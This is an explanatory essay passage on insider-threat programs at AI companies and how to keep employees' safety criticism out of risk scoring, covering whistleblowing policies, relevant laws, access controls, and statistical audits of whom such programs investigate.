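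Further facts could make one explanation much more likely than the others:

- Are the 300 files all test results that bear on her concern, or do they include source code and customer lists?
- Are they still on her laptop, or did she send them to a personal account?
- Did she rename or encrypt them to hide what they were?
- Has she accepted a job with a competitor?

The team can answer most of these questions from a narrow search of the file transfers, without reading her messages. It should then ask her. Her answer won't prove much on its own, because a thief could also claim to be preserving evidence, but she may be able to point to a remark someone made about deleting the results, and the team can check whether it was made.

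The company can also reduce the risk without knowing her motive. Its lawyers could store a complete copy of the test results where neither she nor her manager can alter it, tell her they have done so, and ask her to delete hers. If she was worried about losing the evidence, she would then have less reason to keep her copy. A refusal would be some evidence of another motive, though she may just not trust the lawyers.

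### When the person who reports an employee is the subject of her complaint

The manager who called the researcher disgruntled is the one she accused of hiding test results. He may be right about her mood, and he probably knows her work better than anyone else in the company. But he benefits if the company attributes her concern to resentment, because then nobody needs to check his summary.

A manager's description can distort the assessment even if he doesn't lie. Palo Alto University's *What Should Forensic Psychologists Consider When Conducting Violence Risk Assessment* warns of anchoring, in which the first number or description people are given pulls their later judgments toward it. It also warns that even well-trained experts can give way to pressure from parties who want a particular result. These warnings are about legal cases, but a referral that begins with the word "disgruntled"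 could have the same effect. An assessor who looks at the file transfers before reading the manager's description is more likely to judge them fairly.

The manager who referred the employee should be a witness in the assessment but have no vote in it. The team could check for a conflict of interest by asking human resources whether she has an open complaint against him. Human resources can answer yes or no without handing over the complaint, so the check needn't put a confidential grievance in a security file.

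Comparing dates also helps. If the manager recorded worrying behavior in January and the researcher filed her concern in March, his report is more credible. If his first note about her attitude is from the day after she filed it, the team should give the note little weight and look for evidence from people with nothing at stake.

But the team can't drop every referral from someone the employee has accused. An employee who expects to be caught stealing could file a complaint against his manager to make the manager's suspicions look like revenge. In both situations, the team should rely on evidence that doesn't come from the employee or the manager, such as access logs or the accounts of colleagues outside the dispute.

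Other members of the team may have conflicts of interest too. The company's lawyer has to consider lawsuits if the software does miss tumors, and the head of operations may want the release to go ahead. CISA recommends regular and even unannounced audits by an outside team to protect personal information. The same auditors could also review a sample of cases in which the employee had complained about the person who reported her, and check whether the company investigated the complaint.

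### Fixing the cause of a grievance

Even a fair assessment doesn't resolve the original grievance. If the employee was right about a bad manager or an unfair pay rule, other employees probably feel the same way, and assessing them one by one won't fix the problem. DHRA's *Participant Guide*, a Pentagon training document, states that mismanagement can deepen dissatisfaction and disgruntlement and so raise the risk of an insider incident. On this view, an employer can reduce that risk by managing people better.

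In 2016, CERT began to study whether positive incentives could reduce insider threats. Moore (2017), in *Modeling the Influence of Positive Incentives on Insider Threat Risk Reduction*, contrasts negative incentives, which are meant to force employees to behave, with positive ones, which give them reasons to want to. Moore accepts that monitoring and punishment are necessary but argues that too much of them can alienate staff and make insider threats worse.

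The CERT team first looked at three well-known incidents. It rated how absorbed the insiders were in their work, how close they were to their coworkers, and how much they felt the organization valued them and treated them fairly (perceived organizational support). All three ratings were low, and the rating for support was extremely low. Like the earlier offender studies, this one did not compare the insiders with harmless employees.

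The team then surveyed a group for people who set up insider-threat programs, which had members from about 100 organizations, and received 23 responses. Among organizations, a one-point rise on the scale for perceived support went with a drop of about one point on the scale for how often insiders deliberately misbehaved (slope −1.04, statistically significant at the 95% level).

This is the best-known evidence for the idea, but it is weak. Moore calls the survey exploratory and says the result doesn't generalize to other organizations with insider-threat programs. Organizations that chose to reply may differ from those that didn't. The slope doesn't show how closely the 23 organizations fall along the line. The survey also measured misbehavior in general, most of which is presumably much less serious than sabotage or espionage.

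The survey also can't show that support reduces misbehavior. An organization that has caught several thieves may bring in stricter rules, which then make the staff feel less supported. And if the people who answered were running the programs, they were guessing how supported their colleagues felt. Someone who deals with misconduct all day may take a gloomy view of both the support staff feel and how they behave.

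Moore simulated an organization with about 1,000 employees to estimate the possible benefit. At the start, 45% are dissatisfied and 18% of the whole workforce is disgruntled. The 18% is a Gallup survey's figure for "actively disengaged" employees. Moore assumed that 0.2% of disgruntled employees begin an attack each year, so 180 disgruntled people would begin 0.36 attacks a year, or about one every three years.

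In the simulation, greater support leads to fewer disgruntled employees and so fewer attacks. But Moore assumed that only disgruntled employees become attackers, which produces this result, so it isn't evidence that support works in a real company. Although the model was designed to explain attacks by disgruntled insiders, its assumptions imply that 499 out of 500 disgruntled employees don't start one in a given year.

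A proper test would introduce better management in some departments and not others, then compare them. Because attacks are so rare, the trial would have to be very large. If Moore's figures are right and better management halves the number of attacks, a year-long trial with 100,000 employees in each group would produce about 36 attacks without better management and 18 with it. Researchers could run a smaller trial if they counted minor misconduct, but they would then have to assume that measures that reduce minor misconduct also prevent serious attacks.

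CERT still recommends positive incentives, which are one of the 22 practices in Gardner and colleagues' 2021 guide. This is reasonable even though the evidence that they reduce insider attacks is weak, because fair pay and competent supervisors benefit an employer anyway. Moore cites a large body of research linking them to better performance and to staff staying longer. A list of resentful employees is less likely to benefit the employer if it doesn't prevent attacks.

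An employer can respond to many grievances without finding out who is aggrieved. An anonymous survey can show that one department feels badly treated, and the employer can then look at how that department is run. Moore presents positive incentives as a form of deterrence that needs no detection. However, the survey has to cover enough people to hide who gave each answer. In a team of four with one furious member, the employer would soon work out who it was.

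Other grievances can't be resolved anonymously. If a manager wrongly withheld a bonus, payroll and human resources need to know whose it was before they can pay it. But they don't need to tell the insider-risk program unless the employee has also done something that suggests harm.

Support of this kind does less for people who object to what the organization is doing. Moore's examples include flexible hours, help with personal problems and pay that matches the rest of the industry. The X-ray researcher might welcome all of these and still believe that the software misses tumors. Having someone other than her manager repeat the tests would address her concern, and that person doesn't need to know who asked for them.

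## How AI companies can keep safety criticism out of risk scoring

AI companies pay safety researchers to test a product for faults and object if it isn't ready, much as the X-ray researcher did. Some of these researchers can also access the model weights, which are the company's most valuable secrets. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone with a copy and enough computers can run the model. So a company has equally good reasons to watch these researchers closely and to let them object.

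### What the companies have made public

OpenAI and Anthropic have both advertised for insider-risk investigators, and their job postings are some of the best public evidence of what the work involves. Anthropic's *Insider Risk Investigator* posting describes someone who sorts alerts, analyzes logs, interviews employees, and works with human resources and legal staff. The investigator also uses Claude, the company's model, to speed up the analysis. OpenAI's *Insider Risk Detection Engineer* posting, now closed, described similar work, plus searches of publicly available information. Both postings use almost the same words to describe developing and refining indicators, but neither lists any.

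Other OpenAI job postings give a better idea of what the company worries about. *Security Engineer, Insider Threat Detection & Response* mentions abuse of access, theft of intellectual property and new risks within AI infrastructure. *Secure Manufacturing and Stealth Investigator* covers suspected leaks about unreleased products. The investigator combines records of employee activity, building access and "collaboration metadata," which presumably means who shared files or messages with whom.

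OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI do not appear to have published their insider-threat indicators, so outsiders can't tell whether a complaint or an angry message raises an employee's risk score. All five companies may already ignore both, but their employees can't check.

The companies have published a little more about whistleblowing. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports AI employees who raise concerns, called OpenAI's policy the most comprehensive of any leading AI company's (*OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy*, 2026). At that time, xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had published no policy. Anthropic had published one that covers only breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for developing dangerous models safely. AIWI notes that Anthropic had not published its policies on other misconduct.

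A secret whistleblowing policy isn't necessarily a bad one. The Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025) gave Google an average of 4.9 out of 10, OpenAI 4.8, Anthropic 4.7, Meta 2.2 and xAI 1.0. Google and Anthropic got those averages despite scoring only 2 and 0 for how easily the people covered could find the policy. The scores predate OpenAI's January 2026 revision of its policy.

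OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) prohibits retaliation and encourages "good faith" disagreement, but it gives the security department a large role. Employees may report misconduct to a team called Global Security Investigations, and Security is one of the departments that may lead an inquiry. The policy's examples of misconduct include leaking to the media, mishandling restricted data and setting up unauthorized communication channels. Security's involvement makes sense for misconduct such as theft, but the policy has no rule on whether the insider-risk program may later use what an employee reported.

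AIWI's *Anonymous Sources* summarizes press reports from February 2026 that OpenAI's security team built a version of ChatGPT with access to internal Slack messages, email and documents. The team reportedly gave it news articles, which it compared with internal material to find out which employees had access to the leaked information. The account comes from a single anonymous source. The search began with an actual leak, so it is easier to justify than scoring employees' moods. But the tool could also read conversations about safety, and having access to a leaked document doesn't show that an employee leaked it.

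A dispute at OpenAI brought the subject to a much wider audience in October 2026. The company fired three safety researchers for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organization, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Sinkewicz's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (2026). The firings followed an internal security investigation, according to The News International's *OpenAI fires workers over mishandling sensitive data* (2026). In 2024, OpenAI had dismissed two other researchers over alleged leaks.

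The three researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, said OpenAI had used pretexts to punish them for speaking out about safety or working with outside researchers, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). OpenAI denied this and said they had mishandled sensitive information. Both accounts could be partly true, because an employee can break a rule that the company enforces mainly against its critics. Public reports don't show that a grievance indicator or risk score played any part in the firings.

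### Why criticism and security risk overlap so much

A researcher testing whether an unreleased model could help someone carry out a cyberattack might ask for a version without safeguards, run tests overnight and save thousands of the most dangerous answers. She might discuss her methods with researchers at an outside evaluator, then tell the company's leaders they should delay the launch. An analyst using a standard list of indicators could note odd hours, large downloads, outside contacts and opposition to a company decision, although the researcher was only doing her job.

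Her opinions will probably be strong too. Many safety researchers join AI companies because they think the technology could cause a catastrophe, and the companies recruit them partly by talking about that danger. Anthropic wants even its insider-risk investigator to understand what is at stake in AI safety, according to its job posting. An employee who takes the danger seriously may decide that the company is falling short of its mission. If the program treats her statements as disloyalty, she comes under suspicion for beliefs the company encouraged when it hired her.

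The security case is just as strong. A company can't recall stolen model weights the way it can change a stolen password. The thief can make more copies, train the model further to remove its safeguards, and run it where the company can't monitor it or switch it off. The possible thieves include foreign governments, and Anthropic's job posting favors candidates who know how government spies and hackers work. A company that ignored its own employees as a possible threat would overlook the people who can reach the weights most easily.

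Sincere critics can also do harm. An employee who wants to prove that a model is dangerous might give a journalist test results that include working instructions for an attack. A criminal who found the instructions could use them, however good her motive was. She might also trust the wrong person or send the files through a hacked account.

AIWI reports that in all six of the named whistleblower cases it studied, the person tried internal channels before going outside. The cases don't show how many internal critics ever disclose anything, because AIWI started with people who went public, just as the offender studies started with offenders. Security officers could still treat an internal complaint as an early sign of a leak and find some support here for watching critics, but in these cases the company also had a chance to deal with the concern first.

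Critics who take their concerns outside the company usually don't take model weights. AIWI's 16 anonymous cases on AI safety, from March 2025 to February 2026, involve insiders who gave journalists documents or accounts of events, and none involves stolen weights. This is weak evidence about how often thefts happen, because AIWI collects whistleblowing cases and would be unlikely to list a theft. Still, someone who thinks a model is too dangerous to release has little reason to give it away. Weights need strict technical controls, while documents mainly need clear rules about who may see them and where employees can take a concern.

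Outside advice on protecting model weights also focuses mostly on technical controls. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) advised companies to keep all copies of the weights on a few monitored systems and give fewer people access. It also recommended insider-threat programs. A company can follow all of this advice without recording employees' opinions of a product launch.

### What the law allows a program to do with a concern

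California's SB 53 is the most specific US law on this subject. It applies to companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, but most of its obligations cover only those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to a summary by METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR also lists whistleblower protection among the subjects covered by a group of laws that includes SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, Illinois' SB 315 and the EU's AI Act.

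Under SB 53, a company may not retaliate against employees responsible for managing critical safety risks when they make a report the law protects. The company can't, for example, fire a researcher or cut off her access because she made such a report. Large developers must also offer an anonymous channel for these reports. An insider-risk program that used login records to identify who wrote a report would defeat the channel's purpose.

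The act has no rule on risk scores, though, and it doesn't protect everyone who criticizes an AI company. A designer who thinks a chatbot is bad for teenagers may have no responsibility for catastrophic risks, and her concern may not be about one. AIWI praises OpenAI for not limiting its anonymous line to the employees the act covers.

Other state laws may help employees SB 53 doesn't cover. The law firm Debevoise warns employers in *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026) that people fired after raising concerns about AI risks may sue under California or New York labor law.

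European law does more to limit who can learn that someone made a report. In the EU appendix to its policy, OpenAI promises not to reveal the person's identity, or details that someone could use to work it out, to anyone beyond authorized staff without the person's explicit consent, unless the law requires it. An insider-risk analyst without authorization therefore shouldn't learn from the compliance office that a particular engineer filed a concern. AIWI points out that this promise appears only in the EU appendix, so employees elsewhere can't tell whether they have the same protection.

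EU rules give employees only a limited right to publish what they know. According to OpenAI's summary, the rules may protect someone who goes to the media if a report to the company or an authority got no proper response, if the public faces imminent danger, or if reporting to an authority would risk retaliation or the loss of evidence. Insider-risk teams in Europe can still investigate leaks, but they can't assume that every disclosure to a journalist is unlawful.

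Congress has considered a federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act, but the bill had not become law by January 2026, and a later AIWI post still called it proposed. Existing federal law leaves a large gap for people who complain only to their employer. The Supreme Court has ruled that the Dodd-Frank Act, a financial law, protects whistleblowers from retaliation only if they report to the Securities and Exchange Commission.

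These laws mostly restrict what a company does to an employee after a report. Companies would have to adopt their own rules to keep criticism out of the score.

### Name acts, never opinions

An indicator should describe an action by an employee that an investigator could check without knowing the employee's opinions. Two analysts reading the same log should be able to agree on whether the action happened. The table shows how a company could replace some common kinds of indicator.

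| Instead of this | Look for this |
|---|---|
| Hostility toward leadership | A threat to damage a system or hurt someone |
| Disloyalty to the mission | Sending restricted files to an unapproved account or device |
| Unusual interest in other teams' work | Trying to get around a refusal of access |
| Resentment after a poor review | Turning off logs, or renaming files to hide their contents |

Threats should count toward a risk score even though they are speech, because an employee who announces a plan to delete a database has done more than criticize the company. A prediction that a model will hurt people is not a threat. If the wording is ambiguous, a person should read the whole conversation before the statement affects anyone's score.

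A company that waits for an act will sometimes notice an attacker later than one that monitors moods, because more of the saboteurs Keeney and colleagues studied had seemed disgruntled than had taken technical steps to prepare. It will also still flag critics who copy files to use as evidence. But it won't have to investigate hundreds of unhappy employees to find one who might be dangerous.

Some programs seem to work partly this way. MITRE reports that mature programs don't look for general disgruntlement, and OpenAI's job posting for a security engineer emphasizes access abuse and theft. But no AI company seems to have publicly ruled out indicators based on opinion.

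A public commitment matters more now that language models make it easy to search employees' messages for opinions. AIWI lists an April 2025 Reuters report that Trump administration officials told Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) managers that Elon Musk's cost-cutting team was using AI to look for "anti-Trump or anti-Musk language" in staff communications. The EPA denied it. Whether or not the report was accurate, a company that already searches its messages with a language model could do the same by changing the model's instructions.

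### Write down what never counts

A company should also give analysts and employees a list of conduct that can't raise a score or justify opening a case. For an AI company, it could include:

- raising a safety concern, whether in a meeting, a chat channel or a formal report
- contacting a regulator, a legislator or a lawyer
- arguing against a launch, a customer or the company's strategy
- signing an open letter or belonging to a lawful campaign group
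- discussing pay or working conditions with coworkers
- refusing to work on a project, or resigning in protest
- asking for information through the normal procedure

To enforce the list, the company could require analysts to name the act that prompted each case. A supervisor would reject any case that cited excluded conduct as a reason. If an employee criticized a launch and also copied model weights to a personal drive, the analyst would open a case for the copying and leave out the criticism.

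The entry on contact with outside researchers would be the hardest to write, because safety staff need to compare methods and check one another's results but could reveal secrets while doing so. After OpenAI fired the three researchers, they wrote that colleagues had become afraid to work in ways that had been "an integral part of working at OpenAI," as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026). Clear written limits could have prevented some of the dispute if such contact was normal, as they say, and would make OpenAI's case easier to prove if they shared something that any researcher would have known was secret.

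A useful rule would name the outside organizations employees may talk to and the kinds of information they may share with each. For example, employees could discuss published work with anyone, but unreleased test results only with evaluators under contract. Lawyers tend to write such rules cautiously, so the company would lose some useful informal conversations. It could reduce the loss by naming someone who can approve unusual requests within a day.

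A thief could also learn from the list what the company doesn't watch. This risk seems small because nothing on the list helps anyone copy weights. A spy could file a safety concern hoping for protection, but the company would still investigate any unauthorized transfer.

The broader list is still a proposal, but the government has tried a narrower version. Executive Order 13587 and CERT's guide are both meant to keep insider-threat programs away from legally protected disclosures, but neither excludes ordinary disagreement. OpenAI tells employees that they are always free to report concerns to outside authorities, but that policy is a promise about retaliation and doesn't specify what analysts should leave out of a risk score.

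### Keep complaints and performance disputes out of the score

The next safeguard is to separate the records. Compliance would keep its reports in a system that insider-risk staff can't search, and human resources would stop sending performance ratings and grievances to those staff. They would still learn when someone is leaving or changing jobs, because they need those dates to close accounts on time, but they don't need to know the reason, such as an argument with a manager.

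Sometimes a concern is a report of a security breach. If an engineer tells Compliance that a colleague is stealing model weights, Compliance has to pass the facts about the colleague to investigators, but it can do so without naming the engineer or adding anything to her record. If investigators need to interview the engineer, Compliance can ask for her consent first, except in an emergency.

At OpenAI, reports that go straight to Global Security Investigations would be harder to separate from risk scoring. A separate intake team could receive them and delete the reporter's name before an investigator sees the case. Anthropic employees can raise safety concerns in a general forum, through an emergency system or through an anonymous channel, according to the company's *Voluntary commitments*. If a scoring tool can read the forum, keeping the anonymous reports in another database does little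 to protect people who criticize the company openly.

To keep safety criticism out of risk scoring, a company that uses a language model to search Slack and email would have to block the model from reading compliance mailboxes, messages with lawyers and channels set up for safety concerns. For other conversations, it could limit searches to a named leak or transfer and log every question an investigator asks the model. An auditor could then spot a request for, say, a list of the most negative people on a safety team.

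The main drawback of withholding personnel files from analysts is lost context. Human resources may know of an innocent explanation for a strange download, or know that an employee has threatened someone. An exception for threats would let analysts learn the more dangerous facts. To check for innocent explanations, an analyst who already has evidence of a suspicious act could ask human resources a specific question, such as whether the employee's job changed that week. This is slower than opening the whole file, and the analyst may sometimes not know what to ask.

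European companies already have to do part of this, because they must protect the identity of people who report wrongdoing and justify any new use of personal data. After the CIA's security staff circulated excerpts from whistleblower communications, Senator Grassley proposed keeping such communications separate. No AI company seems to have promised to go further and keep all ordinary complaints and performance disputes out of the score.

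### Control access the same way for everyone

A company with strong controls on its model weights has less need to guess which employees might steal them. It can require a second person to approve every export, limit how fast data leaves the system, and have permissions expire when a task ends. These controls should apply to executives, security staff and enthusiastic supporters of the company as well as to critics.

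Equal treatment also means that raising a concern doesn't change anyone's access. If a researcher loses access to a model the day after she criticizes it, she can't finish testing it, and her colleagues will see what happened. The company should remove her access only if her job no longer requires it or she has done something for which anyone else would lose access. Debevoise advises companies to consider involving a lawyer before cutting off access for someone who has raised a concern about a possible legal violation.

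This rule has been tried more than the others. Banks have long required two employees to open a vault or approve a large payment. When Anthropic activated a stricter security standard in May 2025, it announced that two people would have to authorize access to model weights and that it was limiting how fast data could leave. Neither measure depends on what employees think of the company.

If 100 people each need one two-person approval a day and each approval takes a colleague five minutes, the company spends a little over eight hours a day on approvals, about one full-time job. Frustration may be a bigger problem, since researchers who have to wait for access may look for ways around the system. Colleagues may also start to approve requests without reading them, so the company needs to check a sample of approvals.

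Even good controls won't stop two employees who collude or someone who photographs a document on a screen. The controls also protect model weights better than ideas, because an employee can memorize an important training method. For leaks of that kind, the company still has to rely on investigation and giving people good reasons to keep its secrets.

### Get independent approval before opening a case

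Before investigators open a case on an employee who has raised a concern, someone outside Security and the employee's management chain should review the evidence. The reviewer would ask whether the company would open the same case on an employee with identical logs who had never criticized it. The reviewer could be a member of the board's safety committee or a retired judge paid a fixed fee.

But if only critics' cases need approval, investigators will know from the request that the employee has raised a concern. The company would also need a list of critics to know when the rule applies. The FBI had the same problem when it talked about whistleblowers who "register." Anonymous reporters wouldn't be on the list. Most objectors at OpenAI wouldn't be on it either, because the company encourages employees to discuss safety concerns in research meetings and launch reviews before they turn to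 Compliance.

A company could avoid these problems by sending every proposed case to the same reviewer. If it opens 40 cases a year, the reviewer would see fewer than one a week on average. Because every case would be referred, a referral wouldn't tell investigators whether the employee had raised a safety concern. People who raised a concern anonymously or over lunch would also get the same protection as those who filed a form.

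A thief could finish copying the weights while the reviewer reads the file, so urgent action can't wait for approval. Automatic controls should stop a suspicious transfer immediately, whoever started it, and investigators could preserve the logs without approval. They would need approval for anything more intrusive, such as reading the employee's messages or interviewing her colleagues.

The reviewer has to be independent in practice, so a law firm that works for the company may not be the best choice. Debevoise says that outside lawyers can provide some independence and also strengthen a company's claim that its investigation is covered by legal privilege, which would let it refuse to hand over the records. AIWI regards such claims as a weakness in OpenAI's policy, because they could make it harder for an employee to prove retaliation. The company could promise in advance to release the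 reviewer's decision if the employee sues.

In many countries, police need a judge's approval to search a home. None of the AI companies appears to require a similar outside review before it opens an insider-risk case, but they have taken smaller steps. OpenAI, for example, checks for conflicts of interest before it assigns a misconduct report to a team, which should help if the report is about someone on that team.

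### Delete unfounded cases

An investigation that finds nothing should not make another one more likely. Otherwise, a researcher cleared in March may reach the threshold for another inquiry in June because of points from the first one. When investigators close a case as unfounded, the company should remove the related alerts and notes from the scoring system and recalculate the employee's score. It should also delete anything that a machine-learning model could use as an example of a suspicious employee.

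Deleting every copy right away would be a mistake. If the researcher later sues for retaliation, the file may be her best evidence that the company investigated her without good reason. OpenAI's policy lists failing to keep records subject to a legal hold (an order to preserve evidence) as misconduct. A sensible compromise is for someone outside the insider-risk program to keep a sealed copy that analysts can't access, then destroy it once the time for legal claims has passed.

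By deleting closed cases, the company loses some ability to notice slow patterns. A careful spy might have a good explanation for each of three odd downloads, and only someone who saw all three would become suspicious. To reduce this risk, the company could delete a case soon after closing it if investigators found an innocent explanation, but keep it for a fixed period, such as a year, if they couldn't find out what happened.

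Article 5 of the GDPR prohibits companies in Europe from keeping personal data longer than they need it, so they should have some schedule for deletion. It doesn't set a time limit for insider-risk cases, and a company could argue that security requires keeping the data for a long time. The proposal to reset the score after an unfounded case goes beyond what Article 5 requires.

### Audit whom the program investigates

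Even with these rules, a company should check whether its insider-risk program investigates critics more often than other employees. Suppose it has 2,000 employees, 100 of whom raised a concern in the past year. The program opened 40 cases that same year, and eight of them were about those 100 employees.

The group makes up 5% of the staff, so if concerns had nothing to do with the choice of cases, about 5% of the 40 cases, or two, would be about its members. The company found four times as many. To see how often luck alone would produce such a gap, treat each case as an independent draw with a 5% chance of landing on someone in the group. The probability of eight or more is:

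**P(8 or more) = the sum, for k from 8 to 40, of C(40, k) × 0.05ᵏ × 0.95⁴⁰⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.0007**

Here C(40, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* cases out of 40. The result is about 7 in 10,000. If each case must be about a different person, it falls to about 6 in 10,000. Luck is therefore a poor explanation for the gap, and the company should find out what else could have caused it.

Employees who raise concerns may trigger more alerts because of retaliation, but differences in their jobs could also explain much of the gap. Safety researchers are more likely to raise concerns, and they also handle sensitive files more often, which produces more alerts. Suppose 400 employees have access to the model weights, including 60 of the 100 who raised concerns.

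| Employees | Number | Raised a concern | Cases opened | Cases expected to be about people who raised a concern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With access to weights | 400 | 60 | 30 | 4.5 |
| Without access | 1,600 | 40 | 10 | 0.25 |
| Total | 2,000 | 100 | 40 | 4.75 |

Within each row, people who raised a concern should make up the same share of cases as of employees. On that basis, the company would expect 4.75 cases among them rather than two, and would see eight or more by chance about 9% of the time. The gap is still worth examining, but it is less surprising.

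The cases may also be connected. If three of the eight employees shared one document and the company investigated them together, they are closer to one event than to three. Counting them as a single case leaves six out of 38, and the probability of six or more is about 1 in 100. An employee who learns that she is under investigation may then file a concern, so the audit should count only concerns filed before the case opened.

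Even if one of these explanations is correct, the company may still be at fault. Safety staff might trigger more alerts because someone set their thresholds lower, or because managers report them after arguments about a launch. Comparing critics only with colleagues who have the same access would hide a bias against the whole safety team. The auditor should therefore look at both comparisons and ask why the company monitors one team more closely than another.

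To find the cause, an outside auditor could mix the eight files with 16 of the other 32 and remove the names and any mention of a concern. Experienced investigators would then decide which cases they would have opened. If they would have opened nearly all of the 16 but only three of the eight, the company has probably used a lower standard for opening cases on critics. The auditor should also check who referred each case and whether that person was the subject of the employee's complaint.

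The company can also compare outcomes. If investigators confirmed a violation in one of the eight cases against critics but in 12 of the other 32, they may have been opening cases against critics on weaker evidence than they required for other employees. But with so few cases, a difference at least that large in the same direction would arise by chance about 18% of the time. To be more confident, the company would need several years of records or a careful reading of the files.

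An audit can also miss a real problem. Suppose the program is twice as likely to open a case on someone who has raised a concern, and the company orders a review whenever five or more of the year's 40 cases are about such people. With that bias, about four cases would be about them in an average year, so the company would order no review in roughly two years out of three. A normal-looking count in one year is therefore weak evidence that the program is fair.

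The auditor needs a list of people who raised concerns and a list of people under investigation, and the company should never let its own analysts combine the two. Compliance and the insider-risk program could each send its list to the auditor, who would return only totals. Those totals would leave out anonymous reporters and people who raised their concerns in meetings.

The results could go to the board with the quarterly whistleblowing reports that SB 53 requires large developers to give their officers and directors. AIWI found that OpenAI's policy doesn't mention these reports, although the company may produce them anyway. Publishing the totals would let employees judge the program. None of the six developers compared in AIWI's *AI Companies* publishes the outcomes of its whistleblowing system. A company with few cases could combine several years' totals before publishing so that nobody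 could identify the people involved.
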